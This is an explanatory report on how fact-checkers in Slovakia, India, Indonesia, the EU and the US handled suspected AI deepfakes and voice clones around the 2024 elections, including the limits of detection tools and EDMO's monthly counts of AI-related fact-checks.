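# International Fact-Checking Network Members and AI Deepfakes in the 2024 Elections

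## The fact-checkers and what they expected of 2024

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) is an association of organisations that check public claims and publish their findings. In 2024, when more than 50 countries held elections, its members examined suspected AI fakes of politicians in India, Indonesia, the European Union, the United States and elsewhere. Many members had expected large numbers of these fakes, but most of what they checked was older and simpler: real footage with false captions, recycled video and crude edits.

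### The network and its members

The Poynter Institute, a journalism non-profit in Florida, launched the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) in 2015. The network trains fact-checkers, holds an annual conference called GlobalFact and maintains a Code of Principles. According to the IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2024), organisations sign the Code to show that they meet common standards of transparency, independence and methodology. An applicant becomes a signatory only after it has been verified as meeting those standards. Signatory status indicates that an organisation works to these standards, but it does not guarantee that any particular verdict is right.

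The IFCN had 143 verified signatories in December 2024, while Duke University's Reporters' Lab had recorded 446 fact-checking organisations worldwide, according to *From Fact-Checking to Debunking* (Rodríguez-Pérez, Sánchez-del-Vas and Tuñón-Navarro, 2025). India had 17 signatories by mid-2024, the most of any country and five more than the United States, according to *Lessons Learned from the Fact-Checking Collective That Covered India's National Elections* (Global Investigative Journalism Network, 2024). Of the 137 signatories that answered the IFCN's survey in early 2024, 68% had ten or fewer full-time employees. Nearly two thirds took part in Meta's third-party fact-checking programme, which pays independent fact-checkers to rate posts.

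Europe has a second body, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), which verifies its own members and had 55 in December 2024. Some organisations belong to both networks, so adding the two totals would count them twice.

Fact-checkers do two different jobs. The older one is checking politicians' claims, for example by comparing an unemployment figure that a minister quotes in a debate with the official statistics. The other is debunking, which means checking whether a picture, text or recording that is already spreading, often from an obscure account, is what it purports to be. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues attribute the growth of debunking partly to time, since a viral post usually takes less work to check than a political claim, and partly to funding from technology companies. In the IFCN's survey, 58% of respondents said they did both jobs in roughly equal parts, 31% dealt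 mostly with internet misinformation and 11% mostly with politics. Suspected AI fakes usually fall under debunking, and they are awkward to check because no official statistics can show that a private conversation never took place.

### Deepfakes, voice clones, cheapfakes and false context

A deepfake is audio or video, made or altered with AI, that misleads people into thinking someone said or did something they did not. GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes* (2024) describes one that the Ukrainian fact-checkers StopFake exposed, in which a top general appeared to denounce President Volodymyr Zelensky. The forger had laid synthetic imagery and sound over a real video of the general from the year before.

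A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice. Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, automated phone calls used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to urge people not to vote. The man who made the recording told NBC News that it took him less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar.

Cheapfakes need only ordinary editing, such as cutting, slowing or relabelling. In Turkey's 2023 presidential campaign, President Erdoğan's staff used a clip, probably made by merging two separate videos, that showed his opponent alongside a leader of the banned Kurdistan Workers' Party. The category overlaps with deepfakes, because some people also call a clip a cheapfake when it combines an AI voice with unaltered footage. A Pakistani clip from early 2024 could be called either, since it combined real footage of a candidate with a fake voice calling for an election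 boycott.

False context means genuine material presented with a wrong date, place or meaning. Before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a former member of parliament, Peter Marček, posted a video of what he said were American soldiers near a bridge in Bratislava. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP established that the soldiers were Italians helping to protect Slovak airspace (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023, *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*). GIJN also counts such mislabelled footage as a cheapfake, but "false context" is more exact when nobody has edited the material.

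### Why 2024 looked dangerous

Worry about AI-generated false information was widespread by the start of 2024. The World Economic Forum placed it second on its list of the risks most likely to set off a global crisis that year. The Munich Security Conference cited that list alongside its own polling, which showed a steep rise in public concern about AI.

Fact-checkers had a narrower and better-founded fear of fake audio. Olga Yurkova, a co-founder of StopFake, told GIJN that a fake video may glitch around the face, but fake audio has no visual clues and spreads easily through private WhatsApp chats. She added that even trained analysis of a voice takes time and may be wrong. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that making a convincing fake took only one minute of a person's speech and a service costing five dollars a month.

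The human rights organisation WITNESS had a panel of about 40 experts that journalists could send suspicious clips to. Four of the six high-impact cases that the panel chose to investigate in depth were audio. Because the cases were hand-picked, they don't show how common audio fakes were, but they do explain why Shirin Anlen, who managed the project, thought the field was less prepared for audio than for video. Access to technical tools was a more general problem, which about 46% of respondents to the IFCN's survey named among their biggest challenges, second only to money.

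In 2022 the journalist Craig Silverman predicted to GIJN that elections would be most vulnerable in their last 48 hours, when nobody has time to vet or refute a recording. Slovakia later became the widely cited example of this.

### The Slovak recording of September 2023

On Thursday 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a clip lasting two minutes and 13 seconds appeared on Telegram. It showed still photographs of Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal, pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, an investigative reporter at the newspaper Denník N. Two voices discussed buying votes in Roma settlements and how to pay Tódová without anyone noticing, in a conversation that never happened. The sound was poor, and subtitles spelled out the words. A legally required 48-hour silence had just begun, which bars Slovak media from reporting on the election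 and politicians from commenting on it.

The Times' *Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?* (2023) reported that another fake clip, from a few days earlier, portrayed Šimečka as planning to double the price of beer.

*Fake voices of Europe*, a reconstruction by the International Press Institute and the German newspaper taz, gives the day's chronology. The file dates from 10.04 a.m. At 12.05 p.m. Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former justice minister, forwarded it to his Telegram followers from an account whose owner nobody has identified with certainty. It reached its largest audience after Marček posted it on Facebook at 3.05 p.m.

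AFP's fact-checkers, who review Slovak posts for Meta, began work at 3.45 after a tip from expert contacts, not from Meta. Robert Barca, who handled the case, told Kőváry Sólymos that he knew of no affordable and reliable way to detect AI-generated audio. He asked specialists in technology, social platforms and hybrid threats (hostile acts short of war, such as disinformation) for their opinions, and marked the exact moments in the recording where the intonation and melody of the speech sounded unnatural. AFP published at 9.51 that evening. ANSA's *Disinformation alarm in Slovakia fuelled by IA* (2023) quotes AFP as saying that no instrument could detect AI content with absolute certainty, but that the recording had several anomalies and the voices were not natural. The Slovak fact-checkers Demagog agreed, and Facebook flagged the video as false the same day.

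AFP based its verdict on the judgement of trained listeners, expert opinion and the denials of the two people concerned. The verdict was sound, but a determined sceptic could dismiss it because AFP had no measurement to support it.

The chronology suggests a milder conclusion than Wired's *Slovakia's Election Deepfakes Show AI Is a Danger to Democracy* (2023), which reported that the silence rules made the clip hard to debunk widely. Denník N called the video a hoax at 3.58, less than an hour after Marček's post. The police warned of manipulated recordings at 4.41, and AFP published its full analysis before midnight. Ján Hargaš, who dealt with disinformation for Progressive Slovakia, complained to IPI that the damage takes hours while the reaction takes days. In this case the reaction also took hours, but the clip had already spread to TikTok and chain emails, and it stayed up on Telegram.

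It is still not known who made the recording. On the same day, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of manipulating the election in Progressive Slovakia's favour, a claim consistent with the recording. Daniel Milo, who led the Slovak interior ministry's centre for hybrid threats, noticed the similarity but said he could not prove a connection. In January 2024 a prosecutor declined to open an investigation.

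### Did it swing the election?

Smer, the party of former prime minister Robert Fico, who wanted to end military aid to Ukraine, won with 22.9% of the vote, ahead of Progressive Slovakia with 18.0%. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) said outright that an altered video had swung the result. GIJN's guide to audio fakes said the recording "helped swing" the election, but gave no evidence and put the clip in the wrong month.

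The recording cannot explain why the exit polls differed from the vote count, although the usual argument that it swayed the election starts from that difference. Both exit polls had Progressive Slovakia narrowly ahead, and then Smer won the count. But pollsters conduct exit polls after people have voted, so any voter whom the recording had swayed two days before would already show up in them as a Smer voter. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, attribute the difference to Fico's supporters distrusting pollsters and being less willing to talk to them. Tomáš Valášek, vice-president of Progressive Slovakia, gave The Times much the same explanation.

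Polls from before the clip make a better comparison. Six pollsters finished their fieldwork between 24 and 26 September. Four had Smer in front, and the other two had Progressive Slovakia ahead by 0.3 percentage points. On average, Progressive Slovakia stood at about 18% and Smer at just under 20%. In the election, Progressive Slovakia matched its average almost exactly, while Smer beat its own by about three points. There is little sign that the recording drove voters away from Šimečka on balance, if that was its purpose. Valášek said the same at the time, citing the party's own analysis, though a party has reasons to say that its campaign ended well.

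The clip may instead have brought out people who would never have voted for Šimečka. Veronika Hincová Frankovská, the project leader at Demagog, thought it might have. In *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, Afifi goes further and argues that the recording played a key role in mobilising disenchanted voters, but concedes that the analysis is speculative for lack of data. Smer's extra three points are consistent with this, but equally consistent with late switching from smaller parties (the far-right Republika finished well below its poll average) or with supporters whom the pollsters had been missing all along.

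AFP counted more than 100,000 views of the clip, plus another 30,000 from one Instagram post. Smer's lead was about 148,000 votes. The clip would have had to move some 74,000 people from Progressive Slovakia to Smer to produce that lead by persuasion alone. That is more than half of the viewers on AFP's count, even if every view was a different voter. The comparison is rough because an analyst at the Slovak company Gerulata Technologies put the audience in the hundreds of thousands, and nobody can count chain emails or private Telegram groups. It makes a decisive effect look unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

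De Nadal and Jančárik call the story of an election swung by deepfakes reductive. They note that pro-Kremlin websites had been trying to influence Slovak opinion since at least 2010, and that before the vote only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. Many listeners therefore already suspected what the fake about vote-buying seemed to confirm. They still take the clip seriously, and are particularly troubled that well-known politicians shared it as genuine. But their commentary does not measure the recording's effect, and neither does Afifi's paper. That would have required questioning the same voters before and after 28 September and recording which of them had heard the clip, and none of these writers had such data. The claim that the recording decided the election is therefore unproven, and the exit-poll version of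 it is mistaken.

### Sarajevo, June 2024

Nine months later, other fact-checkers were having the same difficulty as Barca. On 26 June 2024, IFCN members on an elections panel at the GlobalFact conference in Sarajevo described AI as the biggest challenge in their work, according to Rappler's *AI biggest challenge of fact-checking elections around the world* (2024). Jency Jacob, managing editor of the Indian fact-checking organisation BOOM, said voice clones had made up over 70% of the AI-generated disinformation in the national election India had just held. Jacob compared the work to "fighting tanks with sticks and stones". Jacob said fact-checkers could often see for themselves that a video was fake, but needed detection tools to show why in a published article. These tools estimate how likely it is that a recording or image came from AI, and background noise or music was enough to confuse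 the ones they had.

Katie Sanders, editor-in-chief of the American organisation PolitiFact, called the tools "spotty" and expected voice clones to be a factor in the US presidential election that November. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at Britain's Full Fact, said that its staff could consult experts, run a recording through detectors and still be unable to say with authority whether it was synthetic. Jacob wanted the technology platforms, which employ the best engineers, to build something better. The panel complained about how hard it is to prove that such recordings are fake, not about how many there were.

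## India and Indonesia: checking suspected fakes and the limits of detection tools

Indian fact-checkers had already tried to ease the difficulty that Jency Jacob described in Sarajevo. Most such organisations are too small to employ a forensic scientist, so some arranged to share detection tools and outside experts. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, an Indian network of fact-checkers and publishers, founded the Deepfakes Analysis Unit (DAU) for this purpose with Meta's support. The unit received suspect recordings through a WhatsApp tipline, which the news agency PTI said would open on 25 March 2024. Voting in the national election ran from 19 April to 1 June.

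### From the tipline to a published report

Pamposh Raina, who heads the unit, explained its procedure in *Year of elections* (2024). Someone who doubts an audio or video file forwards it to the tipline, where a bot guides them through the submission. Meta promised this service in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu in *MCA’s WhatsApp Helpline* (2024). The unit's staff first review the file themselves. If they suspect any part of it is from AI, they run it through several detection tools, some free and others available through partnerships. When at least three tools indicate AI, the unit refers the file to forensic experts. After the experts reply, the unit publishes a report on its website and sends a copy to the person who submitted the file.

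The three-tool rule therefore determines which files go to experts, before any verdict is reached. This saves the experts' time, but if the unit applied the rule strictly, a fake that evaded the tools would never reach the experts, who are the most likely to catch it.

The unit judges only whether a recording is synthetic or authentic. It leaves the wider fact-checking to 12 partner media organisations, whose articles it includes in its replies. It also reports abuse to the makers of AI tools. ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning, banned a series of users as a result.

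### The fake Aamir Khan endorsements

In mid-April 2024, a 31-second video appeared to show the Bollywood actor Aamir Khan mocking Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). Khan seemed to say that every Indian should have at least 1.5 million rupees, and that anyone who did not should beware of *jumlas*, or false promises. The sum was a reference to a speech from Modi's 2014 campaign that opponents treat as a promise to put that amount in every bank account. The clip ended with an appeal to vote for the opposition Congress party.

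Vasudha and Menon (2024), in *Aamir Khan Warning Against ‘Jumlas’?*, checked the Aamir Khan clip for the Indian organisation Newschecker. They noticed that Khan's lips did not match the words, and they heard the name of his old television show, *Satyamev Jayate*, over the closing music. They found a promotional video on the show's YouTube channel with the same footage but a different soundtrack. In the original, Khan says that every Indian should have ten million rupees and invites viewers to find out more on Sunday. Adhikari (2024), in *Clips of actor Aamir Khan slamming BJP, supporting Congress use deepfake audio*, compared the two versions and showed that the forger had changed only a few phrases.

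This proved that someone had altered the clip, but not that they had used AI. The DAU addressed that question in a report of 17 April. TrueMedia's detector rated the video "highly suspicious" overall, but scored it only 7% for a synthetic face. A second tool, AI or Not, put the probability that the audio was AI-generated at 60%. The unit then sent the clip to Hany Farid's team at Berkeley, who separated the speech from the music and were confident that the voice was fake. They thought the forger had swapped the soundtrack without trying to match the lips.

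The 7% score was correct because the face really was Khan's, but a newsroom that had tested only the face could have cleared a fake. The 60% score correctly suggested manipulation, but only weakly, and the firm finding came from Farid's team. Vasudha and Menon name only these two tools, so it is unclear whether the clip met the three-tool threshold or the unit referred it anyway.

The unit used three tools on a second Khan video, which also laid a false endorsement of Congress over an old promotional clip. Hive and TrueMedia both indicated manipulation, and a tool from Loccus gave an authenticity score of 36.07%. Newschecker (2024) took this to mean that only 36.07% of the audio was authentic, but such scores normally express a tool's confidence that a recording is real, not the share of it that is real. This mistake by a professional fact-checker suggests that the public could easily misread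 the scores too.

In *Video Of Ranveer Singh Criticising PM Modi Is A Deepfake*, Das (2024) reports that another fake from the same week used a clone of the actor Ranveer Singh's voice over a real interview. The detection company Deep Media (2024) scored the audio at "67%+ Fake" and labeled it highly likely fake. The company was right, but its label suggests much more certainty than the score.

### A real interview that politicians called a deepfake

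On 15 April the president of Congress's youth wing posted a clip of Dinesh Lal Yadav, a BJP member of parliament and candidate. In it, Yadav blamed unemployment on people who have many children and praised Modi for having none. Amit Malviya, who ran the BJP's online operation, called the video a deepfake. Yadav agreed, claiming that AI had cloned his voice and that anyone could see his lips didn't match the words.

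The interview was real. Shah (2024), in *Video of BJP's Dinesh Lal Yadav blaming population growth for unemployment*, traced the full version to a local YouTube channel and obtained the original file from the reporter, Santosh Kushwaha. Its metadata gave a recording time of 3.38 p.m. on 13 April. The DAU ran the video through four tools, all of which indicated that it was not AI-generated. BOOM also obtained the raw file, and Chatterjee (2024), in *Video Of BJP's Nirahua Is Not A Deepfake*, found that somebody had moved Yadav's closing remarks to the start of the clip, though Shah judged this did not change their meaning.

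Yadav had a point about the lips, as Alt News (2024), another Indian fact-checking outlet, noticed a discernible lag between sound and picture in the viral copies. A similar mismatch had helped to expose the Khan videos, but this recording was genuine. A mismatch is therefore a reason to look for the original, which settles whether the recording is genuine. Several news outlets, including WION and News18, had meanwhile repeated Malviya's claim.

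Fact-checkers cannot always get hold of an original recording. In April 2023 a BJP politician released two audio clips in which Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, then finance minister of Tamil Nadu, seemed to criticise his own party's leaders. He called the clips fabricated. According to The Quint's *'Blame it on AI'*, WITNESS's panel of experts ran three tests and judged the second clip authentic, contradicting his denial, but could reach no conclusion on the first. A detection company got the same results, and the first clip's authenticity remains unresolved.

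### What Indian fact-checkers counted

Raina reported fewer deepfakes than videos with synthetic audio during the election. By the end of voting, the tipline had received hundreds of different files, most of them videos. Many were cheapfakes with an AI voice. Others were closer to jokes, with politicians reciting lines from Bollywood films.

*2024 Elections Report* (Jacob, 2024) covers 258 election fact-checks that BOOM published or analysed between March and May. Only 12, just under 5%, involved AI: nine voice clones and three deepfakes. Old or unrelated footage accounted for 111, and cropped, morphed or otherwise manipulated material for another 53. Voice clones made up 75% of the AI cases, consistent with the figure of over 70% that Jency Jacob gave in Sarajevo.

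AI-generated material made up an even smaller share, 2%, of what members of the Shakti collective checked, while 86% was visual material of some kind, according to the Forum on Information and Democracy's *Deepfakes during elections* (2024). The two percentages overlap, since an AI-made video is also visual. DataLEADS, a Delhi media company, led the collective with funding from Google. The collective circulated fact-checks among newsrooms and translated them into regional languages.

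Published figures for Shakti's size differ because they count different things. The Forum on Information and Democracy counts more than 300 journalists from at least 50 newsrooms. The founder of DataLEADS, writing for GIJN just after the election, counted more than 260 fact-checkers, reporters and editors who worked together daily. *Fact-Checking Election Misinformation & the ‘Shakti’ of Collaboration* (Mallick, 2024) reports that the partners distributed over 6,000 debunks across languages and states. One partner, The Quint, contributed over 300 fact-checks of its own.

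Mayank Vatsa's department at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, which built a detection tool called Itisaar, expected to process between 50,000 and 100,000 deepfakes. In three months it handled 800 to 1,000, Vatsa told Rebelo (2024) in *Deepfakes Underwhelm As Political Parties Rely On Cheap AI Voice Clones*. The department had expected at least 50 times the number it handled, though one laboratory's workload doesn't show how many deepfakes were circulating.

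Vatsa attributed this to language. Developers had concentrated on English, and a convincing lip-synced video in Hindi or another Indian language required money and specialists that few people had, while a voice clone required neither. Days before Delhi voted, two videos used cloned voices of news anchors to announce invented opinion polls, and a Facebook page spent roughly 5,000 rupees promoting each video. Vatsa disagreed that people had exaggerated the danger, and compared a forger to a cricket bowler, who has six balls but needs only one good one to take a wicket.

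In February 2024, 15 organisations and more than 200 individuals asked India's parties to promise not to make deceptive synthetic media, but none did. Waghre (2026), in *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India*, concludes that technical limits, rather than restraint by the parties, kept the number of AI fakes low. Later events support this conclusion. On the eve of voting in Maharashtra's state election that November, the BJP's official account posted supposedly leaked conversations about a scam. Analyses by BOOM and Logically Facts indicated that at least three of the clips were AI-generated, and they were still online in January 2026. Alt News' *Year in review* identifies 2025 as the year when Indian fact-checkers had to confront AI fakes directly.

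Another complaint about 2024 is that alarm over deepfakes drew attention away from more common falsehoods. BOOM checked nine items of old or unrelated footage for every one that involved AI. Rebelo argues that the press underreported a deeper problem, the unwillingness of Facebook and X to discipline political parties. This is a fair criticism of the coverage, but it does not show that the platforms moved staff or money away from ordinary misinformation. Meta was still paying 11 Indian organisations to check posts of every kind when it backed the DAU.

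### Indonesia: deception and open campaigning

Indonesia voted on 14 February 2024, before the DAU existed. The campaign's first prominent AI case came in October 2023, when a video showed President Joko Widodo (Jokowi) speaking fluent Mandarin. The communications ministry called it misleading and AI-made, and matched it to an older video on the YouTube channel of a US-Indonesian society, according to Tempo's *Kominfo Ministry Asserts Jokowi's Speech in Chinese Produced by Deepfake* (2023). Jokowi had given the original speech in English at a dinner in the United States in 2015. Tempo's fact-checkers rated the video false, according to a record in the claim database CIMPLE. As in the Khan case, the older footage showed that the video was fake. *Indonesia Elections 2024* (Rayda, 2024) reports that copies spread especially among Jokowi's critics, who wanted to portray him as pro-China.

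The second case had no footage to trace. In January 2024, a video carried audio of what sounded like Surya Paloh, a party leader, scolding Anies Baswedan, the presidential candidate he was backing, over poor poll numbers. Experts told Rayda that the voices were similar but the pronunciation, phrasing and word choice were out of character. Anies warned a rally that AI could now make such recordings. The evidence, careful listening and a denial, was the same kind AFP had used in Slovakia.

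*Deepfakes and Selective Belief* (Muhtadi and Wihardja, 2024) reports face-to-face interviews with 2,020 voters across Indonesia in the last days of the campaign. Of these, 23.2% said they had already come across this recording, and 17.6% believed the conversation had happened. Fewer voters (18.6%) had come across a fake video of another candidate, Prabowo Subianto, speaking Arabic, but more (28.2%) believed it. The interviewers played both fakes to everyone, so the believers include people who had not come across them before. Voters who had leaned towards Anies before the campaign were less likely to believe the recording that embarrassed him. The survey does not show that either fake changed a vote.

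Both of those fakes presented invented events as real. The video that Erwin Aksa, deputy chairman of the Golkar party, posted in January is harder to classify. In it, the former dictator Suharto asks Indonesians to vote for Golkar. CNN's Heather Chen reported that it had more than 4.7 million views on X. Suharto died in 2008, and Aksa openly presented the video as a reminder of how important people's votes were, so few adults in Indonesia can have taken it for a new recording.

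The Suharto video therefore arguably belongs less with the deepfakes than with the cartoon Prabowo on campaign posters and the chatbots that answered as Prabowo or his rival Ganjar Pranowo. Titi Anggraeni, an election law expert at the University of Indonesia, took a stricter view, telling Rayda that such videos were disinformation but that the law did not cover them because they defamed nobody. Her objection has some merit, since Suharto never gave the endorsement and could not consent to it. Still, fact-checkers had little to test, because the dispute was about what parties may do with a dead man's likeness. BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign* reported that activists took the matter to the election commission.

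### Why the tools fail

Developers train a detection tool on real and synthetic recordings until it can pick out small differences between them, such as odd textures around a mouth or regularities in a generated voice. The tool then scores how closely a new file resembles the synthetic examples. Anything that hides the differences makes the score less reliable.

Background noise and music make speech harder to analyse, which is why Farid's team removed the music before analysing Khan's voice. Compression, which shrinks files as they pass between apps, discards fine detail in pictures and sound. In Dimplify's *Results Summary*, a detection report on a clip of the Indian writer Sudha Murty, the video model's result was inconclusive because the frames were low-resolution, although both audio models rated the voice as AI with high confidence. Short clips also contain less to measure. Rakesh Dubbudu,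 founder of the Indian fact-checking organisation Factly, said in an article carried by Magzter that existing detectors cannot give conclusive proof for clips under ten seconds, which Factly now sees more often.

Language probably affects detection too. Developers may have had few good synthetic recordings in Tamil or Javanese to train their detectors on. If so, the shortage that held back Indian forgers in 2024 would also have hindered the people trying to catch them.

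Detection tools can produce conflicting results because their makers train them on different material and because they analyze different features. One may analyze faces and another voices, so opposite results for the same video can both be correct.

Even a good tool produces many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a newsroom tests 1,000 clips, of which 20 (the 2% that Shakti found) contain AI, with a tool that is right nine times out of ten. It will catch 18 of the fakes but also flag 98 of the 980 other clips, so fewer than one flag in six is correct. Requiring three such tools to agree would cut the false alarms to about one and still catch 14 or 15 fakes if the tools made their mistakes independently, but they often don't, because the same loud music can mislead all three. The DAU had one advantage over this newsroom, because people send a tipline clips they already suspect. Still,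 the example shows why the unit asks for several tools and wants a person to decide.

Deepfake detectors performed much worse in use than in laboratory tests. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested them on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had encountered in 2024, gathered from social media and from users of a detection platform. The material came from 88 websites and covered 52 languages. The study measured the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine item, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. Leading open-source models scored 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio and 45% lower on images than on earlier benchmarks. A 50% drop from a near-perfect score leaves a detector roughly at guesswork. Commercial tools and models retrained on the new material did better, but neither matched human forensic analysts.

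In March 2025, TikTok users posted what they said was leaked audio of the US vice-president, JD Vance, speaking in private. V.S. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, told Poynter (2025) that the heavy background noise was suspicious because forgers had used noise before to confuse detectors. He isolated the voice and ran it through 20 detection algorithms, seven of which returned a finding that the other 13 did not share. The fact-checkers also had a simpler reason to doubt the audio, because the people who posted it had not explained where it came from, when it was recorded or how they got it.

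## The European Union and the United States: how much false election content was made with AI

Voters in the European Union's 27 countries elected a new parliament between 6 and 9 June 2024. European fact-checkers had prepared by pooling their articles in a database, Elections24Check. The main study of the database did not record which fakes involved AI, so the best European figure comes from a separate monthly survey.

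### The Elections24Check database

The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) built Elections24Check with backing from the Google News Initiative. EFCSN's *Elections24Check Final report* (2024) counts 3,171 items, about twice as many as planned, from 46 member organisations in 36 countries. More than 80% of the budget paid for fact-checkers' time.

Most items (82%) listed at least one place where the false claim had appeared, but only 62% of those had an archived copy, so some of the original posts may be impossible to re-examine. Participants also had trouble agreeing on categories, particularly how to distinguish a fact-check from a debunk or a "prebunk", which warns readers about a false claim in advance.

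Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues studied the items from 24 May to 24 June 2024. They removed 40 that fact-checkers had rated true and nine that were explanatory or unverifiable, which left 487 from 32 organisations. Of these, 59% used false context, such as a 2012 post about a former politician that was circulating again. Another 33% were fabrications, such as a claim that Pope Francis had congratulated Vladimir Putin on his election victory. Only 8% were manipulated, meaning someone had altered existing material.

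These categories do not measure how much of the material was made with AI. An AI-generated picture could count as fabricated or manipulated. Text was the main format in 54% of items, and a chatbot could have written some of it.

Audio was the main format in seven items (1.4%). This probably understates the number of voice clones, because the researchers assigned each item a single format, based on what the fact-checker had emphasised. They would probably have counted a cloned voice played over pictures, like the Slovak recording, as video.

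Nearly 63% of the items in the database were only indirectly connected to EU politics. Many concerned the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, vaccines or celebrities such as the footballer Kylian Mbappé. So although fact-checkers built the database for an election, it is better evidence of what was circulating during the campaign than of falsehoods aimed at the vote.

### EDMO's monthly count

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of fact-checkers and researchers, asks its members every month how many fact-checking articles they published and how many of those dealt with AI-generated or AI-manipulated content. In May 2024, the last full month before the European Parliament elections, 59 of 1,643 articles (4%) dealt with such content, according to EDMO's *EU-Related Disinformation Keeps Growing Before the EU Parliament Elections* (2024). Falsehoods about the EU itself accounted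 for 250 articles, a record at the time.

EDMO had predicted that AI fakes would not circulate in large numbers in Europe before the vote because the technology was still too limited. Waghre later reached the same conclusion about India. The number of fakes rose as the tools improved, as would be expected if technical limits had kept it down.

| Month | Fact-checking articles | Articles on AI content | Share | Organisations replying |
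|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 1,643 | 59 | 4% | 34 |
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% | 32 |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% | 38 |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% | 32 |
| September 2026 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% | 35 |

The October figure was a record, and EDMO's *AI-Generated Disinformation Hits a New Record in October as Information Integrity Crumbles* (2025) linked it to the launch of several AI generators that year. December set another record. EDMO's *AI-Generated Disinformation Is on the Rise* (2026) said people share so much of this material because it earns money from engagement on social media and helps extremists and hostile states polarise debate.

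The share has risen and fallen since. It fell in May 2026 and rose by four percentage points in June, according to EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026). It fell again in August and returned to 15% in September, according to EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026).

Much of the growth had little to do with elections. Three of the four most widespread false stories of October 2025 involved AI: footage of Hurricane Melissa, videos of the theft at the Louvre and a picture of Zelensky in platform shoes. A fashion for AI videos of football fans, often sexualised, probably caused the rise in June 2026. September's examples included floods in Nepal, a volcanic eruption in Indonesia and a picture of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, wearing a Palestinian flag at the United Nations. The 15% is therefore not the proportion of election falsehoods that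 now come from AI.

### What the share measures

EDMO told the EESC, an EU advisory committee, that its questionnaire went to 55 organisations covering every member state and Norway. Between 32 and 38 of them replied in the months above. Since June 2026 EDMO has also surveyed fact-checkers outside the EU, but its count of AI content still covers only the EU and Norway, so the change does not distort the series.

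The figures count fact-checking articles, not individual fakes or views. A clip that ten million people watched counts the same as one that a few hundred saw, and a single fake can count several times if organisations in different countries each write about it. The total also depends on what editors choose to check. They may now pick AI fakes more often because readers ask about them or because the articles attract attention. If so, the share of articles about AI fakes would rise faster than the number of fakes.

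Changes in which organisations responded probably do not explain the increase. AFP, Correctiv, Maldita and Newtral, among others, replied in both May 2024 and September 2026. If the share of articles about AI had stayed at its May 2024 level, the September 2026 total would have included about 55 of them, not 235. A few organisations joining or leaving are unlikely to account for the other 180.

Fact-checkers outside the survey describe the same trend. O'Leary (2026), in *What's the harm?*, calls AI content a fast-growing share of what fact-checkers investigate. The article introduces a study by Full Fact and the University of Westminster of 112 falsehoods made or altered with AI, which people had seen tens of millions of times. The researchers selected only falsehoods that involved AI, so the study cannot be used to estimate what percentage of all falsehoods do.

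The share of fact-checks that involve AI is much less certain than the direction in which it is changing. ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) found AI in 94 of 379 fact-checked claims from around the world in May 2026, or 25%. EDMO's figure for the same month was about 11%. ImageWhisperer's sample had shrunk by 56% since the previous period, and it has a different mix of contributors. ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* describes the source as 49 IFCN signatories whose work appears in Google's fact-check database, with 499 claims from the American site Snopes alone. Both percentages are correct for the particular group of newsrooms whose output they describe.

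### Three American cases

On 21 January 2024, two days before the New Hampshire primary, calls using a cloned Biden voice reached between 5,000 and 25,000 phones, according to the state attorney general's estimate. The message told Democrats to save their votes for November, falsely implying that they could not vote in both elections. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party.

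Pindrop, an audio security company, traced the voice to ElevenLabs' software. Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for Biden's challenger Dean Phillips, then admitted commissioning the calls and said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. The Phillips campaign denied knowing about the calls.

Biden won the primary comfortably on write-in votes. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer six million dollars, although a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025. Investigators had advantages that AFP's fact-checkers in Slovakia lacked: the message was plainly absurd, phone companies could trace the calls, and Kramer confessed.

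The second case dates from July 2024, when a YouTuber combined clips from a Kamala Harris campaign advert with a clone of her voice saying she was "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled the video a parody. Elon Musk reposted it on X without that label, and the post received more than 100 million views. Hany Farid confirmed to the Associated Press that the voice was AI-generated.

Most listeners could probably tell that Harris would not say such things about herself. Still, the case is hard to count. The same file was an open parody on one account but arguably a deepfake on another because of Musk's caption.

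PolitiFact's Lie of the Year for 2024 was the claim that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets, which Donald Trump made in the presidential debate of 10 September. It did not require video or voice cloning. City officials had no credible reports of this, and the story came from a third-hand rumour on Facebook. People supported it with genuine material from elsewhere, including a photograph from Columbus of a man carrying a dead goose and police footage from Canton of a US-born woman accused of killing a cat. Both were examples of false context, which was also the dominant technique in the European sample.

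AI played a small part. Trump's supporters shared synthetic pictures of him rescuing cats and ducks, which helped spread the story but did not serve as evidence for it. The consequences in Springfield included at least 33 bomb threats, according to the governor of Ohio. All were hoaxes, but some closed schools. The theme has lasted. EDMO's *They’re (not) eating the cats, again* (2026) describes accusations of cruelty to animals as an easy and effective way to stir up hatred of a group.

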